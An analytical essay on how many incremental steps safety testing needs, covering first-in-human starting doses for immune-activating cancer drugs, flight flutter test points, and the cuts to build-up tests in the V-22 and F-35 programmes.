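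The case for caution is strong for CD3 bispecifics. FDA reviewers calculated the starting doses that different methods would have given for 17 of these drugs. They compared them with each drug's maximum tolerated dose or, if none was reached, the highest dose patients had taken. Three methods gave starting doses close to or above those doses: receptor occupancy, the highest animal dose without severe toxicity, and the highest animal dose without any harm. Starting doses that produced 10% to 30% of the maximum effect in laboratory tests were acceptable for all 17 drugs, and those that produced 50% were acceptable for all but one.

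The reviewers also found that patients tolerated these drugs better with intrapatient escalation, but a dose that is safe for someone who has worked up to it may be unsafe as a first dose for someone else.

A later FDA analysis covered ordinary antibodies as well. Saber (2023), in *Pharmacokinetic Models for First-in-Human (FIH) Dose Selection of Immune-Activating Products in Oncology*, presented preliminary results from a simple model:

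dose = target concentration × human clearance × time between doses

The model estimates human clearance, the rate at which the body removes a drug, by multiplying the monkey's clearance by (human weight / monkey weight)ᵇ. With a 3 kg monkey, a 60 kg person and b = 0.75, human clearance is about 9.5 times the monkey's. With a 70 kg person and b = 0.85, it is about 14.6 times, which raises the starting dose by about 50%.

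Saber classed a calculated starting dose as safe if it was at least three times lower than a dose patients had already taken with reasonable safety. For drugs that bind CD3, 43% of the calculated doses failed, mostly when Saber targeted an average EC50 from all the laboratory tests, regardless of their relevance or sensitivity. With well-chosen tests and the lower clearance estimate, all the doses for these drugs passed, at 4 to 600 times below doses already given. For ordinary antibodies, all the starting doses passed whichever settings Saber used. Even with the average EC50, they were 150 to 36,000 times below doses already given.

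Those gaps equal one to six threefold steps for the CD3 drugs and about five to ten for the ordinary antibodies. The same model can therefore add many unnecessary steps for one class of drug while leaving little margin for another. A larger safety factor for all drugs would better protect patients taking the most dangerous CD3 drugs, but it would also lengthen trials of antibodies that already start too low. However, the gaps don't measure the distance to a harmful dose, since patients might have tolerated more than they received.

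The published version of the analysis, *Pharmacokinetic models for first-in-human dose selection of immune-activating products in oncology* (Saber, Thompson and Leighton, 2024), accepted the simple model but called for choosing its settings carefully for CD3 drugs, because the higher clearance estimate put one product's starting dose too close to a dose patients had received. It concluded that starting doses based on laboratory potency were "suboptimal" for antibodies that block PD-1 or PD-L1, two proteins that restrain T cells.

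The two classes differ partly because of how they work. A CD3 drug switches T cells on, and ERY974 killed tumour cells when it occupied only a tiny fraction of their receptors. An antibody that blocks a restraining signal may have to keep most of the receptors filled. Sims similarly suggested that a drug that activates CD28 might start at 10% occupancy or less, while one that blocks a receptor might start at 90%. By the occupancy formula, going from 10% to 90% takes 81 times the concentration, or four threefold steps.

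### Pembrolizumab and its relatives

Pembrolizumab, which blocks PD-1, shows how many steps the rule can add. Its approved dose is 200 mg every three weeks. Saber calculated a starting dose of 263 micrograms, about 760 times lower, from the antibody's laboratory potency and its clearance scaled from monkeys. Saber made this calculation years after approval, and the real trials began at a different dose.

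Closing a 760-fold gap takes about six threefold dose increases. With three patients per level, 18 people would receive lower doses before anyone got roughly the approved dose. At the 9.3 weeks per cohort that companies reported for small-molecule cancer drugs, six levels would take just over a year. Doubling the dose each time would take nine or ten steps, and the standard ladder's 33% increases would take about 23.

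Some of those 18 patients might still benefit, because the approved dose may be higher than necessary. In the lung cancer trial, a lower dose of pembrolizumab did as well as a higher one, but no dose below 2 mg/kg was tested, which is about 140 mg for a 70 kg patient.

Of the eight approved antibodies that Saber examined, only two had smaller gaps than pembrolizumab. For atezolizumab, which blocks PD-L1, the calculated starting dose was 23 micrograms and the approved dose was 840 mg, a gap of nearly ten threefold steps.

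The FDA reviewers then tried replacing the laboratory potency with the lowest blood concentration that a related antibody maintained between doses in patients. The table gives the results for pembrolizumab. Where the reviewers used two settings, it shows the more cautious one.

| Method | Calculated start | Gap to 200 mg | Threefold steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own laboratory potency, clearance from monkeys | 0.263 mg | 760-fold | 6.0 |
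| Own laboratory potency, clearance of a related drug | 0.448 mg | 446-fold | 5.6 |
| Blood concentration of a related drug | 163 mg | 1.2-fold | 0.2 |
| The same, with a tenfold safety margin | 16.3 mg | 12-fold | 2.3 |

Nearly all the saving comes from replacing the target concentration, and better clearance data hardly help. This suggests that the laboratory test poorly predicted how much drug a patient needs.

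A safety margin is still necessary, because the less cautious setting gave a starting dose of 245 mg, which is above the approved dose. With a tenfold margin, reaching the recommended doses of these antibodies from the starting doses would generally take two to four threefold increases. For pembrolizumab, starting there would skip about four dose levels, or 12 patients at three per level.

This method works only when similar drugs have already reached patients, so it can't be used for the first drug of its kind, as TGN1412 was. Saber used groups of at least three antibodies with the same target, size and format, and couldn't find such a group among the CD3 drugs. The eight antibodies had also all been approved, so the test didn't include any that had turned out to behave differently from similar drugs.

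### Starting higher with a model

Many drug developers now argue that the reaction to TGN1412 went too far. *Industry Perspective on First-in-Human and Clinical Pharmacology Strategies to Support Clinical Development* (2024) describes first trials of T-cell-engaging drugs as lengthy, with many dose levels. In 2026 a working group of the Health and Environmental Sciences Institute, which brings together scientists from companies, regulators and universities, published a commentary titled *FIH dose selection beyond MABEL* (Matsumoto, 2026). The group accepts that MABEL made trials safer, but says that very low starting doses have led to long escalations and doses too low to treat disease. It proposes a decision tree based on each drug's risks, with MABEL as one option alongside doses based on useful activity or on animal safety.

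An earlier paper from the same institute, *Beyond MABEL* (2024), gives a reason to treat immune-stimulating and immune-suppressing drugs differently. Drugs that stimulate the immune system can cause sudden harm, which a very low first dose is better at preventing, while the risks of drugs that suppress it tend to come from long use. Some want to rely less on MABEL, but *Immunocytokines in cancer*, a review of drugs that join antibodies to immune-signalling proteins, still recommends it as the main approach because effects can rise steeply with dose and standard animal tests may miss them.

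The main technical alternative is quantitative systems pharmacology (QSP), which simulates how a drug spreads through the body, binds to cells and produces an effect. For a drug that links T cells to tumour cells, a QSP model can estimate how many links form at each dose and how many are needed to kill a tumour cell. The aim is to choose a starting dose that is likely to give patients some benefit.

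Mackenzie, Fevola and Penney tested this approach retrospectively on blinatumomab, a CD3 bispecific for blood cancers, in *A trimer-based MABEL approach for the First-In-Human starting dose selection*. The drug's first trial started at 0.5 micrograms per square metre of body surface per day, and the maximum tolerated dose was 60. Their model gave starting doses from 0.1 to 30, depending on whether they simulated blood or bone marrow and whether they counted links per tumour cell, per T cell or per volume. All but one of the combinations gave a dose higher than the trial's starting dose, and none exceeded the maximum tolerated dose.

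The choice of model version alone changed the starting dose 300-fold, or about five threefold steps. The highest starting dose was half the maximum tolerated dose, so a single doubling would reach that maximum. A team working on a new drug wouldn't know the maximum tolerated dose, so it couldn't tell which version of the model to trust.

The trial of ISB 2001 is the clearest example of using such a model to start higher. The antibody's CD3 arm doesn't bind to monkey CD3, so the usual animal studies could not guide the dose. Carretero-Iglesia and colleagues built a model from laboratory and mouse data and chose a minimal pharmacologically active dose as the starting dose, substantially above the MABEL. The FDA and an Australian ethics committee accepted this starting dose.

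Early results were encouraging. *Emerging therapeutic agents in multiple myeloma* reports that 9 of 12 patients responded, including 90% of those who received at least 50 micrograms per kilogram. This implies that only two patients received lower doses and that neither responded. Most side effects were mild cytokine reactions, but such a small trial could easily have missed a rare severe reaction.

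Menon, Matsuura and colleagues (2026) report that the model's predictions agreed with preliminary results from the trial. Several of the people behind this work have a commercial interest in it, since the 2024 paper came from the drug's developer and from Certara, a company that sells this kind of modelling and now advertises ISB 2001 as a success. Certara describes the model-based starting dose as "safer", but the trial can't show that because it had no group that started at the MABEL. The trial does suggest that few patients had to take doses too low to work.

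Modelling companies also contributed to the earlier case against MABEL. Betts (2020), a review by scientists including staff of Applied BioMath and Certara, warned that the choice of laboratory test could make starting doses overly conservative. The FDA's findings on PD-1 antibodies support that warning, but they give less support to raising the starting doses of CD3 drugs, where some companies' models had left no margin below doses already given to patients.

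ModeX Therapeutics' *First-in-human dosing model for MDX2004* (2025) applies the method to a drug that activates T cells through three receptors, including CD28, the target of TGN1412. ModeX combined monkey data with laboratory measurements of binding, killing and cytokine release to predict a safe starting dose. For a drug like this, an error in the model could be much worse than having to test a few extra dose levels.

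In June 2026 the FDA issued a non-binding draft guidance on using these models to set MABEL doses, *Quantitative Systems Pharmacology (QSP)-Based Dose Selection for Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level* (2026). *Industry seeks clarity, flexibility, harmonization in guidance for QSP approach* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes how companies responded. Moderna wanted clearer advice on how large an effect counts as minimal. AbbVie asked for examples of when a trial may start above the MABEL. It also warned that results from one or a few patients may be too variable to test a model, which makes it harder to combine this approach with the single-patient cohorts of accelerated titration.

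PhRMA, the US drug industry's trade association, told the FDA that developers of drugs with a new mechanism may have no independent human data to check a model against. It asked the agency to accept other evidence, including laboratory experiments and an understanding of the biology. TeGenero had such evidence for TGN1412. In laboratory and animal studies, the drug and related drugs had mainly expanded the T cells that calm the immune system, with no sign of inflammation.

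## What does an intermediate test point cost, and what can replace it?

Flutter is a self-reinforcing vibration. Air flowing past a wing bends and twists it, which changes the force of the air on the wing. Above a certain speed, each swing is larger than the last, and the wing can break within seconds. Engineers estimate that speed before an aircraft first flies, but their estimates are often unreliable, so pilots approach it in steps. Each step takes flying time, so engineers have long looked for ways to use fewer.

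Intermediate test points protect a crew only if the team can measure something useful at each one. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) describes how early testers used no intermediate points and flew a new aircraft straight to its top speed to see whether it stayed stable. In 1935 Von Schlippe, in Germany, began shaking aircraft at progressively higher speeds and plotting how strongly they responded, because the response grows sharply as flutter approaches. The method worked on several aircraft until a Junkers JU90 fluttered and crashed in 1938, probably because the equipment for shaking the aircraft and recording its response was inadequate.

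### One test point

A modern test point goes roughly like this:

1. The pilot reaches the planned speed and altitude and holds them steady.
2. A device shakes the aircraft through a range of frequencies. It may be a small vane on the wingtip, a moving weight or the aircraft's own control surfaces.
3. Sensors record the vibration and transmit it to the ground.
4. Engineers calculate the damping of each type of vibration, which measures how fast it dies away.
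5. They plot damping against speed, project the trend to the next test point and decide whether to clear it.

With 5% damping, each swing is about 27% smaller than the one before. With 1%, it is only 6% smaller. At zero damping, the vibration never dies away, and flutter begins.

The measurements themselves can be quick. *Flight Testing with the Flutterometer* (Lind, 2003) describes NASA's 2001 tests of the Aerostructures Test Wing, an 18-inch wing flown underneath an F-15 fighter. At each test point, the F-15 flew level for 30 seconds, and then patches on the test wing shook it for 60 seconds.

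Other programmes do much more at each speed. *Flying Beyond Flutter with the X-56A Aircraft* (Schaefer, Suh and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of an uncrewed NASA aircraft with very flexible wings. At each new speed, the team first gave the outer control surfaces a quick jolt and went on only if damping was above 4%. The pilot then tried climbs and turns. Next, the team measured how close the control system was to instability and collected data for its model of the aircraft. Some of the analysis had to wait until after landing.

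Testers can wrongly clear an aircraft if they use cheap methods to shake it in flight. Testers of the Transavia PL12/T-400 relied on turbulence and sharp control movements, and found no flutter. On a later flight in rough weather, its rudder and tail boom oscillated violently. Kehoe describes a 1950s test in which rudder movements caused no flutter at one speed, but small rockets later set it off 5 knots below that speed.

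### What the testing costs

The table gives the amount of testing in several programmes, with figures from Kehoe, Schaefer and colleagues, and Lind's work on the F/A-18 and the test wing. A sweep is one run of the shaker through its frequencies, and a test point may need several sweeps.

| Aircraft | Testing |
|---|---|
| F-14 fighter | 489 sweeps |
| F-15 fighter | 132 sweeps and 156 runs at single frequencies |
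| Gulfstream III business jet | 177 sweeps |
| Gulfstream II ER business jet | 264 sweeps |
| F/A-18 research aircraft | 21 flights, over 250 test points |
| X-56A | 31 flights |
| Aerostructures Test Wing | 4 flights, 21 test points |

Shaking the aircraft takes up only a small part of the time needed for a test point. Each sweep on the F-14 lasted 15 seconds, so all 489 took about two hours. On the test wing, four flights covered 21 points and produced about half an hour of data. Most of the time probably went on reaching each condition, holding it and waiting for clearance. Shortening the sweeps would therefore save little time compared with testing fewer points.

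The cost of a test point depends on how many points fit into a flight. At an invented total of $60,000 per flight, a point costs about $5,000 at the F/A-18's rate of 12 per flight and about $12,000 at the test wing's rate of five. An extra point costs little if the aircraft still has fuel for it, but the full $60,000 if it requires another flight.

The X-56A tests give a rough estimate of how many flights smaller steps would have added. The team raised the speed by 10 knots at a time, and by 5 once the speed was within 10 knots of the predicted flutter speed. That makes about nine speeds from 60 to 120 knots, and the 31 flights average more than three per speed. Using 5-knot steps throughout would have added about four speeds and, at the same rate, about 14 flights. The real number would probably be lower, because some of the 31 flights were for special tests near and beyond the flutter speed.

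By 1995, faster computers had shortened the work at each test point, but Kehoe found that clearing a whole flight envelope took longer than before. Engineers used the computers to analyse more data, and more sophisticated aircraft needed more test points.

Carrying different loads also multiplies the number of test points. The F-16's tendency to flutter depends on which weapons and fuel tanks hang under its wings, and that load changes each time the pilot releases one. An F-16 that takes off with two missiles and two bombs can carry nine combinations of them during the flight, ignoring which side each is on. Toth (2003), in *Nonlinear, Transonic Flutter Prediction for F-16 Stores Configuration Clearance*, reports that the responsible US Air Force office quoted 12 to 24 months to clear a new configuration.

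### Why the steps stay small

In an invented example, an aircraft has damping of 6% at 300 knots, 5% at 350 and 4% at 400. A straight line through these points reaches zero, where flutter begins, at 600 knots, so 450 seems safe. But if damping follows the line only as far as 425 knots, where it is 3.5%, and then falls to zero at 435, a team that accelerates from 400 to 450 will run into flutter on the way.

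Testing every 10 knots would show damping of 3.8% at 410, 3.6% at 420 and about 1.8% at 430, a clear warning with 5 knots to spare. But that warning depends on which speeds are tested, and a team that tested at 425 would go to 435 without it. Steps are sure to give warning only if they are smaller than the range over which damping collapses, and nobody knows that range in advance. Covering 300 to 430 knots takes 14 points at 10-knot spacing, whereas the team using 50-knot steps had flown only three.

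Straight-line projections sometimes work. Kehoe describes an F-16 whose load caused only limited oscillation, so the pilot could safely fly until damping reached zero. A straight line had closely predicted the speed at which that happened. When the Air Force tested a KC-135 tanker with winglets, damping fell gradually and the team stopped in time. Kehoe doubted that the same methods would give enough warning of a sudden drop in damping.

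The Aerostructures Test Wing's damping declined gradually, beginning to fall noticeably at about 375 knots, but the final change to flutter at 460 knots was sudden. Tech Briefs, a magazine about NASA technology, reports that the wing went from stable to unstable in five seconds, during a slow acceleration from Mach 0.825 to Mach 0.830. At its altitude of 10,000 feet, that is a difference of about three knots. The wing lost its boom and roughly 30% of its structure.

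This happened during the acceleration between two test points, which Kehoe considers the most dangerous part of flutter testing. Engineers watch the sensor traces during the acceleration but don't calculate damping. Adding test points divides the same total acceleration into shorter stretches, with a check after each.

### Predicting the worst case

If damping trends can't show how large an increase is safe, a better prediction might. NASA developed a computer program called the flutterometer for this purpose. It combines a mathematical model of the aircraft with measurements from each test point:

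- The program compares the vibration that the model predicts with the vibration that the sensors record.
- It adds ranges of possible error to the model's stiffness, damping and air forces, and widens them until the model's possible responses cover the measurements.
- It then finds the lowest speed at which any version of the model within those ranges would flutter.

At one early test point on the Aerostructures Test Wing, the model needed error ranges of 4% for stiffness and 2% for the air forces to account for the measurements. The range for structural damping was 73%, but damping affects the flutter speed much less. The model predicted flutter at 445 knots without error ranges and at 405 knots in the worst case with them. The actual flutter speed was 460 knots, so the worst-case estimate was 12% too low, which is on the safe side.

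Such a comparison is rare because test teams normally stop before flutter. Lind, Voracek and colleagues explain in *A Flight Test to Demonstrate Flutter and Evaluate the Flutterometer* that flying a full aircraft into flutter would be too dangerous with a pilot aboard, and that using an unpiloted aircraft would be too expensive. The test wing weighed under three pounds and contained no large metal parts, so its fragments were unlikely to damage the F-15.

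Lind (2003), in *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*, used the same flights to compare the flutterometer with four methods that need only flight data:

- Damping extrapolation fits a curve to the damping at each speed and finds where it reaches zero.
- The envelope function uses the overall shape of the decaying vibration.
- The Zimmerman–Weissenburger margin combines the frequencies and decay rates of two vibrations into one number, which falls to zero at flutter.
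- The fourth method fits a statistical model to the way the wing responds to turbulence.

With data from below 350 knots, these four methods gave widely varying predictions, some of them impossible, such as a negative speed. With data from higher speeds, all four converged on 460 knots. The X-56A team later saw the same pattern with the Zimmerman–Weissenburger margin, which was far off at low speeds but within 1 knot of correct when the aircraft was still 10 knots from flutter.

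The four methods did badly at low speed partly because damping had not yet begun to fall. Poor data made their results worse, as only 15 of the 21 test points gave a usable damping figure for the vibration that eventually destroyed the wing. Each curve needed three good measurements, but when Lind analysed each low Mach number separately, there were at most two. The flutterometer can update its estimate from a single good measurement because the model supplies the remaining information.

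Lind suggests starting a programme with the flutterometer and switching to the other methods near the flutter speed it predicts. Suppose that a team starts at 250 knots and the flutterometer predicts a worst-case flutter speed of 405 knots. The team might test at 300, 350 and 400 knots, and take 10-knot steps only after that. It would then reach 400 knots in three test points instead of 15. Most of the skipped points would have added little to the data-only methods' predictions.

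The saving depends on the true flutter speed being no lower than the worst-case estimate, and the test wing was an easy trial of that. The model's prediction was already 15 knots too low, so reducing it further was bound to give a safe answer. If the model had predicted flutter at 510 knots, the same 9% reduction would have given 464, which is above the true speed. A model that wrong might have matched the measurements less well and received wider error ranges, but these flights couldn't test that. Lind acknowledges the problem and recommends a trial with a more accurate model. Tech Briefs reports that in an earlier simulation of an F/A-18, the flutterometer's predictions stayed safe although its model had 10% errors in stiffness and ignored the fuel burned.

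An overly cautious estimate also lowers the speed an aircraft is permitted to fly. Tech Briefs describes a 15% safety margin as normal practice. If flutter must be at least 15% above the top permitted speed, a true flutter speed of 460 knots allows 400 knots, but an estimate of 405 allows only 352. The estimate for the test wing didn't change after the first test point because Lind had allowed the error ranges to grow but never to shrink. A team using that version of the method would still need data from near flutter to recover the other 48 knots.

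A better prediction can also show that a team needs more steps. Lind and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, flutter in the F/A-18 near the speed of sound could begin at about 70% of the air pressure that the model gave without error ranges. A team that had planned large steps there would have reason to make them smaller.

### Measuring while accelerating

Engineers could also save time by measuring damping while the aircraft accelerates. They would not have to stabilise it at each test speed, and they would also get measurements in the dangerous stretches between those speeds.

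This works only if acceleration doesn't distort the measurements. *Expanding a flutter envelope using accelerated flight data* (2000) used calculations and simulations of an F-16 to argue that typical accelerations hardly affect them, and compared the results with flight-test data. Harris (2004), in *Expanding a Flutter Envelope Using Data From Accelerating Flight*, also found the effect too small to matter. He divided the record into windows short enough that the aircraft's behaviour changed little within each, and calculated frequency and damping for each one. He concluded that engineers could, in principle, use these results to predict behaviour at higher speeds and stop before the aircraft became unstable.

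Accelerating continuously could save a lot of time. At half a knot per second, an aircraft gains 100 knots in 200 seconds. Holding speed every 10 knots for 90 seconds of measurement, as the test wing did, takes 15 minutes over the same range, plus the time to accelerate and stabilise.

The method assumes that damping changes slowly compared with the length of a window, and that the analysis finishes soon enough for someone to act on it. The test wing became unstable in five seconds, so a five-second window could have contained the whole change, and the result would have arrived after the wing broke. Shorter windows show changes sooner but contain fewer cycles, which makes the damping estimate less certain. A vibration at 3 Hz completes only 15 cycles in five seconds. Accelerating flight therefore looks most useful well below the predicted flutter speed, and fixed test points look more useful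 closer to it.

Teams have also tried to save time by letting turbulence shake the aircraft. Testers of the P6M flying boat did this in the 1950s so that every minute of flight would produce data without special test points. This works only if the air is rough enough to excite every important vibration. On a modified F-16 that Kehoe discusses, light to moderate turbulence excited only one vibration well, while a wingtip device excited them all.

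### Simulation in place of flight

For the F-16's many weapon loads, the Air Force simulates every combination that a new configuration can produce and flies only those that look prone to flutter. This can remove whole series of flights, but it assumes that the simulation identifies the right combinations to fly. The standard simulation software in 2003 did not model the airflow around the weapons. It often predicted the frequency of the vibration well but could be far off on the airspeed at which the vibration would start.

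Toth tested a more detailed method on two loads. It predicted what type of instability would occur, which helps a team decide what to look for in flight. But small adjustments to the model of the aircraft's structure greatly changed the predicted flutter speed. Lind had the same problem with the first model of the test wing, in which minor changes in mass had extremely large effects. For aircraft this sensitive, simulation is more useful for choosing which loads need flight tests than for predicting how fast each can safely fly.

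Ground measurements can correct some of these errors. In *Accelerating Aircraft Verification and Certification through an Integrated Virtual and Physical Testing*, Hallez, Yadabettu and colleagues (2026) combined simulation with vibration tests on a full-scale F-16 and set up a shared system so that test and simulation engineers work from the same records. They hope to shorten certification, but name matching the model to the measurements as a key difficulty. A ground vibration test can check how the model represents the structure but not the air forces in flight, so errors in predicting those forces would remain.

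When flight data keep matching the predictions, as they did for the X-59, a team has better grounds for a larger next step.

Regulators already accept analysis instead of flight tests at some speeds. An older Federal Aviation Administration rule for small aircraft required flight tests up to the design dive speed and any analysis to cover speeds up to 20% higher. Pilots therefore didn't have to fly above the dive speed, where flutter was most likely. The tests still had to show that damping didn't fall sharply as the aircraft approached that speed.

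### Flying past the limit

The X-56A team chose its steps carefully and also reduced the testing needed at each point. Instead of testing one pair of control surfaces at a time, it moved all five pairs at once, using signals that engineers could separate afterwards. This method assumes that the responses add together, which becomes less accurate if the aircraft behaves differently in large and small movements.

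The programme's main purpose was to make flutter less of a limit. A control system sensed the vibration and moved the control surfaces to suppress it. The aircraft flew to 120 knots, whereas without the system flutter would have begun at 111 to 114 knots, depending on fuel. If such systems prove reliable, designers could use lighter and more efficient wings, but safety would then depend on sensors, software and moving parts working every time. Engineers on a similar project told Aerospace Testing International that their control system raised the flutter speed by 20% in simulation.

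To confirm that the X-56A's control system was preventing flutter, the team briefly froze the control surfaces in flight. It gradually lengthened the freezes from one swing of the vibration to three or four. About 2 knots past the flutter speed, the aircraft was approaching its test limits by the third swing, so the team did not repeat the test at higher speeds.

Lockheed Martin lost an earlier X-56A on its first take-off with flexible wings, before any airborne test point could have given a warning.

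## What happened when aircraft programmes cut build-up points?

Two American military aircraft programmes, the V-22 Osprey and the F-35, dropped many planned tests to save time or money. A V-22 crash killed 19 people in a flight condition that testers had only partly explored, though it isn't clear that the dropped tests would have prevented it. F-35 managers twice decided to skip build-up points. After the second time, Pentagon test officials concluded that skipping them had left gaps in the data and hadn't been efficient.

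### The tests the V-22 didn't fly

The V-22 takes off and lands like a helicopter but tilts its two large rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a letter from the US government's audit office (GAO) to the Secretary of Defense, reports that the V-22's flight tests began in February 1997 and immediately fell behind schedule. Managers restructured the programme several times. They ran tests in parallel, lengthened the intervals between maintenance, relied more on simulators and removed some planned tests.

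One group of tests covered the aircraft's flying qualities, including how it behaved when descending quickly at low speed. The original plan had 103 test conditions. Managers cut it to 49 to get back on budget and schedule, and pilots flew only 33 of those. The other 16 were at 0, 40 and 80 knots with the aircraft heavily loaded.

GAO thought the way the Pentagon used tests encouraged such cuts. A failed test could make a programme look less attractive and put its budget at risk, so managers had a reason to postpone difficult tests. The Panel to Review the V-22 Program, which the Defense Secretary appointed after two fatal crashes in 2000, reported that the V-22 programme had no financial reserve for surprises and that getting more money took about two years. Managers who were already late therefore had few other ways to make savings.

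### The crash at Marana

A rotor holds an aircraft up by pushing air down. If the aircraft sinks quickly with little forward speed, air flows up around the rotor almost as fast as the rotor pushes it down. In this condition, called vortex ring state, the rotor loses lift, and adding power makes the loss worse. A pilot with enough height can escape by gaining forward speed, but otherwise the aircraft usually lands hard. The V-22, however, has a rotor at each wingtip, and if only one loses lift, the aircraft rolls over.

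In April 2000, two V-22s were approaching an airfield at Marana, Arizona, during a night exercise. The leader had a tailwind, began his descent late and came down faster than normal. The second pilot started tilting his rotors 11 seconds after the leader did, and at one point descended at more than 3,900 feet per minute, presumably to keep his position. At a height of 300 feet, his aircraft was flying at 40 knots and sinking at over 2,000 feet per minute. It rolled and hit the ground upside down.

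Military investigators concluded that the rapid descent at low forward speed had most likely caused vortex ring state, a stall of the rotor blades, or both. They named poor coordination by the lead crew as a contributing factor.

The flight manual contained a warning not to descend faster than 800 feet per minute below 40 knots, but it didn't discuss vortex ring state, and the warning was in the wrong place because of a confusion over terms. Navy pilots call vortex ring state "power settling" and a different, milder problem "settling with power". Army pilots reverse the terms, and the engineer who wrote the warning had trained in the Army.

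### Would the missing tests have prevented it?

The Navy's operational testers, quoted by GAO, thought the manual's warning to pilots was so weak partly because testing at high rates of descent was incomplete. Engineers had known since at least 1995 that the V-22 could lose lift in this way, and had rated the danger as potentially catastrophic but unlikely. They hadn't foreseen the violent roll. After the crash, test pilots deliberately entered full vortex ring state seven times in 57 test events, and noticed less warning beforehand than in most helicopters. A few dozen tests were enough to learn a good deal about the danger.

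But those weren't necessarily the tests that managers had cut. GAO doesn't give the rates of descent planned for the 16 unflown conditions. Before the crash, pilots had tested ten points at low speed, and the fastest descents were 1,700 feet per minute at 8 knots and 1,600 at 40 knots. In later tests, the aircraft entered vortex ring state only at 2,600 to 3,900 feet per minute. If the 16 unflown conditions had stopped at about the same rates as the ten, they wouldn't have reached vortex ring state either.

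The heavy loads make this more likely, because a rotor that carries more weight for its size should need a faster descent to enter vortex ring state. The panel counted this as an advantage of the V-22 over ordinary helicopters. By the same reasoning, a loaded V-22 should need a faster descent than an empty one. The unflown tests at 80 knots probably would not have produced vortex ring state, since all seven later entries happened below 40 knots.

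The naval engineers' decision not to explore higher descent rates may have mattered more. They stopped because the ten early points showed that the limit of 800 feet per minute was safe, and the operational test team said it could work within that limit. Five more steps of 200 feet per minute would have taken them from 1,600 to 2,600. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, noted at the time that other military rotorcraft had also relied on general restrictions without exploring this region. But the restriction could protect only pilots who stayed within it, and in a simulator, a V-22 pilot could go from level flight to a descent of 3,000 feet per minute within three seconds.

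DOT&E's *V-22 Osprey*, its report for fiscal 2004, describes extensive further testing in which the aircraft entered vortex ring state under conditions close to those engineers had predicted early in development. The tests also cast doubt on one explanation of the crash, the panel's view that steering inputs near the boundary could set off the roll. When pilots made control inputs inside the region, they delayed the roll. Tilting the rotors forward was a highly effective way to recover.

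So the engineers already had a good estimate of the limit. They didn't know what would happen beyond it, and build-up points short of a limit can't show that. The cuts may well have left pilots less informed than they should have been, but the published evidence doesn't establish that flying the 16 missing conditions would have saved the aircraft. The panel also blamed the manual and suggested that poor communication between engineers and pilots may have been the root cause.

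Another V-22 crashed that December after a hydraulic leak and a software fault, and all V-22 flying stopped until May 2002. When flights resumed, the programme tested fast descents first, and it began each block of testing only when the necessary earlier tests were complete, instead of on a set date.

### The F-35 programme skips ahead

The F-35 fighter has three versions: one for ordinary runways, one that can land vertically and one for aircraft carriers. Its test points fall into two main groups. Flight-sciences points check how the aircraft flies and whether its structure can take the loads. Mission-systems points check the sensors, the software and how they work with the weapons.

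In 2007 only one F-35 had flown, and an electrical fault had kept it grounded since May. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, needed to refill its management reserve, the money a company keeps for unexpected problems. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the report for fiscal 2007, describes how programme managers found the money by cutting tests. They decided to skip intermediate build-up points and go to end points sooner. They also gave up two test aircraft, moved some tests to laboratories and a flying test bed, and planned to combine different kinds of test on the same flight.

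DOT&E warned that the saving might not last, because the team might have to go back and fly the many skipped points if the end points gave unclear results.

The plan soon ran into larger problems. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2009 reports that the team flew only 16 of 168 test flights planned for that year, mainly because the test aircraft arrived late. Independent reviewers then found that the test plan lacked resources and assumed unrealistic productivity. DOT&E's *F-35 JSF* for fiscal 2010 reports that the programme responded by adding flights, test aircraft and room for repeating tests, and expected to finish flight testing in late 2016. The restructuring raised total development funding by 26% to $56.4 billion and delayed completion by five years from the previous baseline, according to DefenceTalk.

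DOT&E attributed the delays to late aircraft, immature software and design problems, so it would be unfair to blame the missing build-up points. But the 2007 cuts can't have done much to protect the budget, since three years later the programme needed far more money and added flights back.

### Points removed and points added

While managers looked for points to remove, the F-35 team had to fly extra ones to investigate faults and to check that each software change hadn't broken something that had worked before. The team added 1,720 of these points in the first 11 months of 2012, according to DOT&E's *F-35 JSF* for that year. DOT&E reported another 1,776 by October 2013 and 1,756 in the first 11 months of 2014. In 2012, for example, the weapons bay doors carried higher loads than engineers had predicted, which blocked many planned points and required unplanned ones.

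DOT&E's annual figures also show roughly how the main plan changed. Points flown plus points remaining came to about 48,600 for flight sciences in November 2012 and about 43,600 four years later, a fall of a tenth. Over the same period, the total for mission systems rose by about a fifth, from 11,000 to 13,300. If DOT&E counted the same way in both years, these totals suggest that the plan for testing the airframe shrank as the team learned more, while the plan for testing the software grew.

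Build-up points also returned. By 2016, planners were budgeting for extra mission-systems points to prepare for harder ones or recheck earlier results. They allowed for 69% more points than the main plan contained, the largest margin they had set for any year.

### The 2016 "quarantine"

By late 2016 the programme was trying to finish testing Block 3F, the software meant to give the F-35 its full combat ability. About 3,600 mission-systems points remained in the main plan, and DOT&E expected another 2,300 on top of that. DOT&E's *F-35 JSF* for fiscal 2016 sets out how managers hoped to shorten the list:

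- They would put the remaining build-up points in "quarantine", which meant setting them aside without yet deleting them.
- Pilots would go straight to complex missions that used many functions of the aircraft at once.
- If a function seemed to work in those missions, managers would delete the build-up points for it as no longer required.

Cutting build-up points is less dangerous in software testing than in envelope expansion. A team expanding the flight envelope needs build-up points for safety, because wing flutter can kill the pilot within seconds. A radar that fails during a practice mission usually just wastes the flight. In software testing, build-up points mostly help engineers find out which part has failed, so they may not need them if nothing has failed.

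Skipping ahead saves money on average only if the complex mission is likely enough to succeed. For example, if eight simple points lead up to a mission that costs as much as four of them, flying everything in order costs as much as 12 simple points. Going straight to the mission costs as much as 4 if it succeeds, but 16 if it fails and the team has to go back and fly the whole sequence. Skipping ahead is then cheaper on average if the chance of success is above one in three. If the mission costs as much as 16 simple points, the chance has to be above two in three.

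The F-35's complex missions needed a test range in Nevada that was expensive and often unavailable, and teams had to repeat many of the flights. The software wasn't ready either. In August 2016, development teams rated most of the mission-systems functions they reviewed as "red" and not yet fit for the complex missions.

A successful mission is also weak evidence on its own. A function that fails one time in five has an 80% chance of working in one mission and a 51% chance of working in three missions in a row. DOT&E accepted that the programme could delete build-up points if other data met the same objectives with enough statistical confidence. It doubted that data from older software would qualify, because each new version could behave differently. By October 2017 there had been 31 versions of Block 3F.

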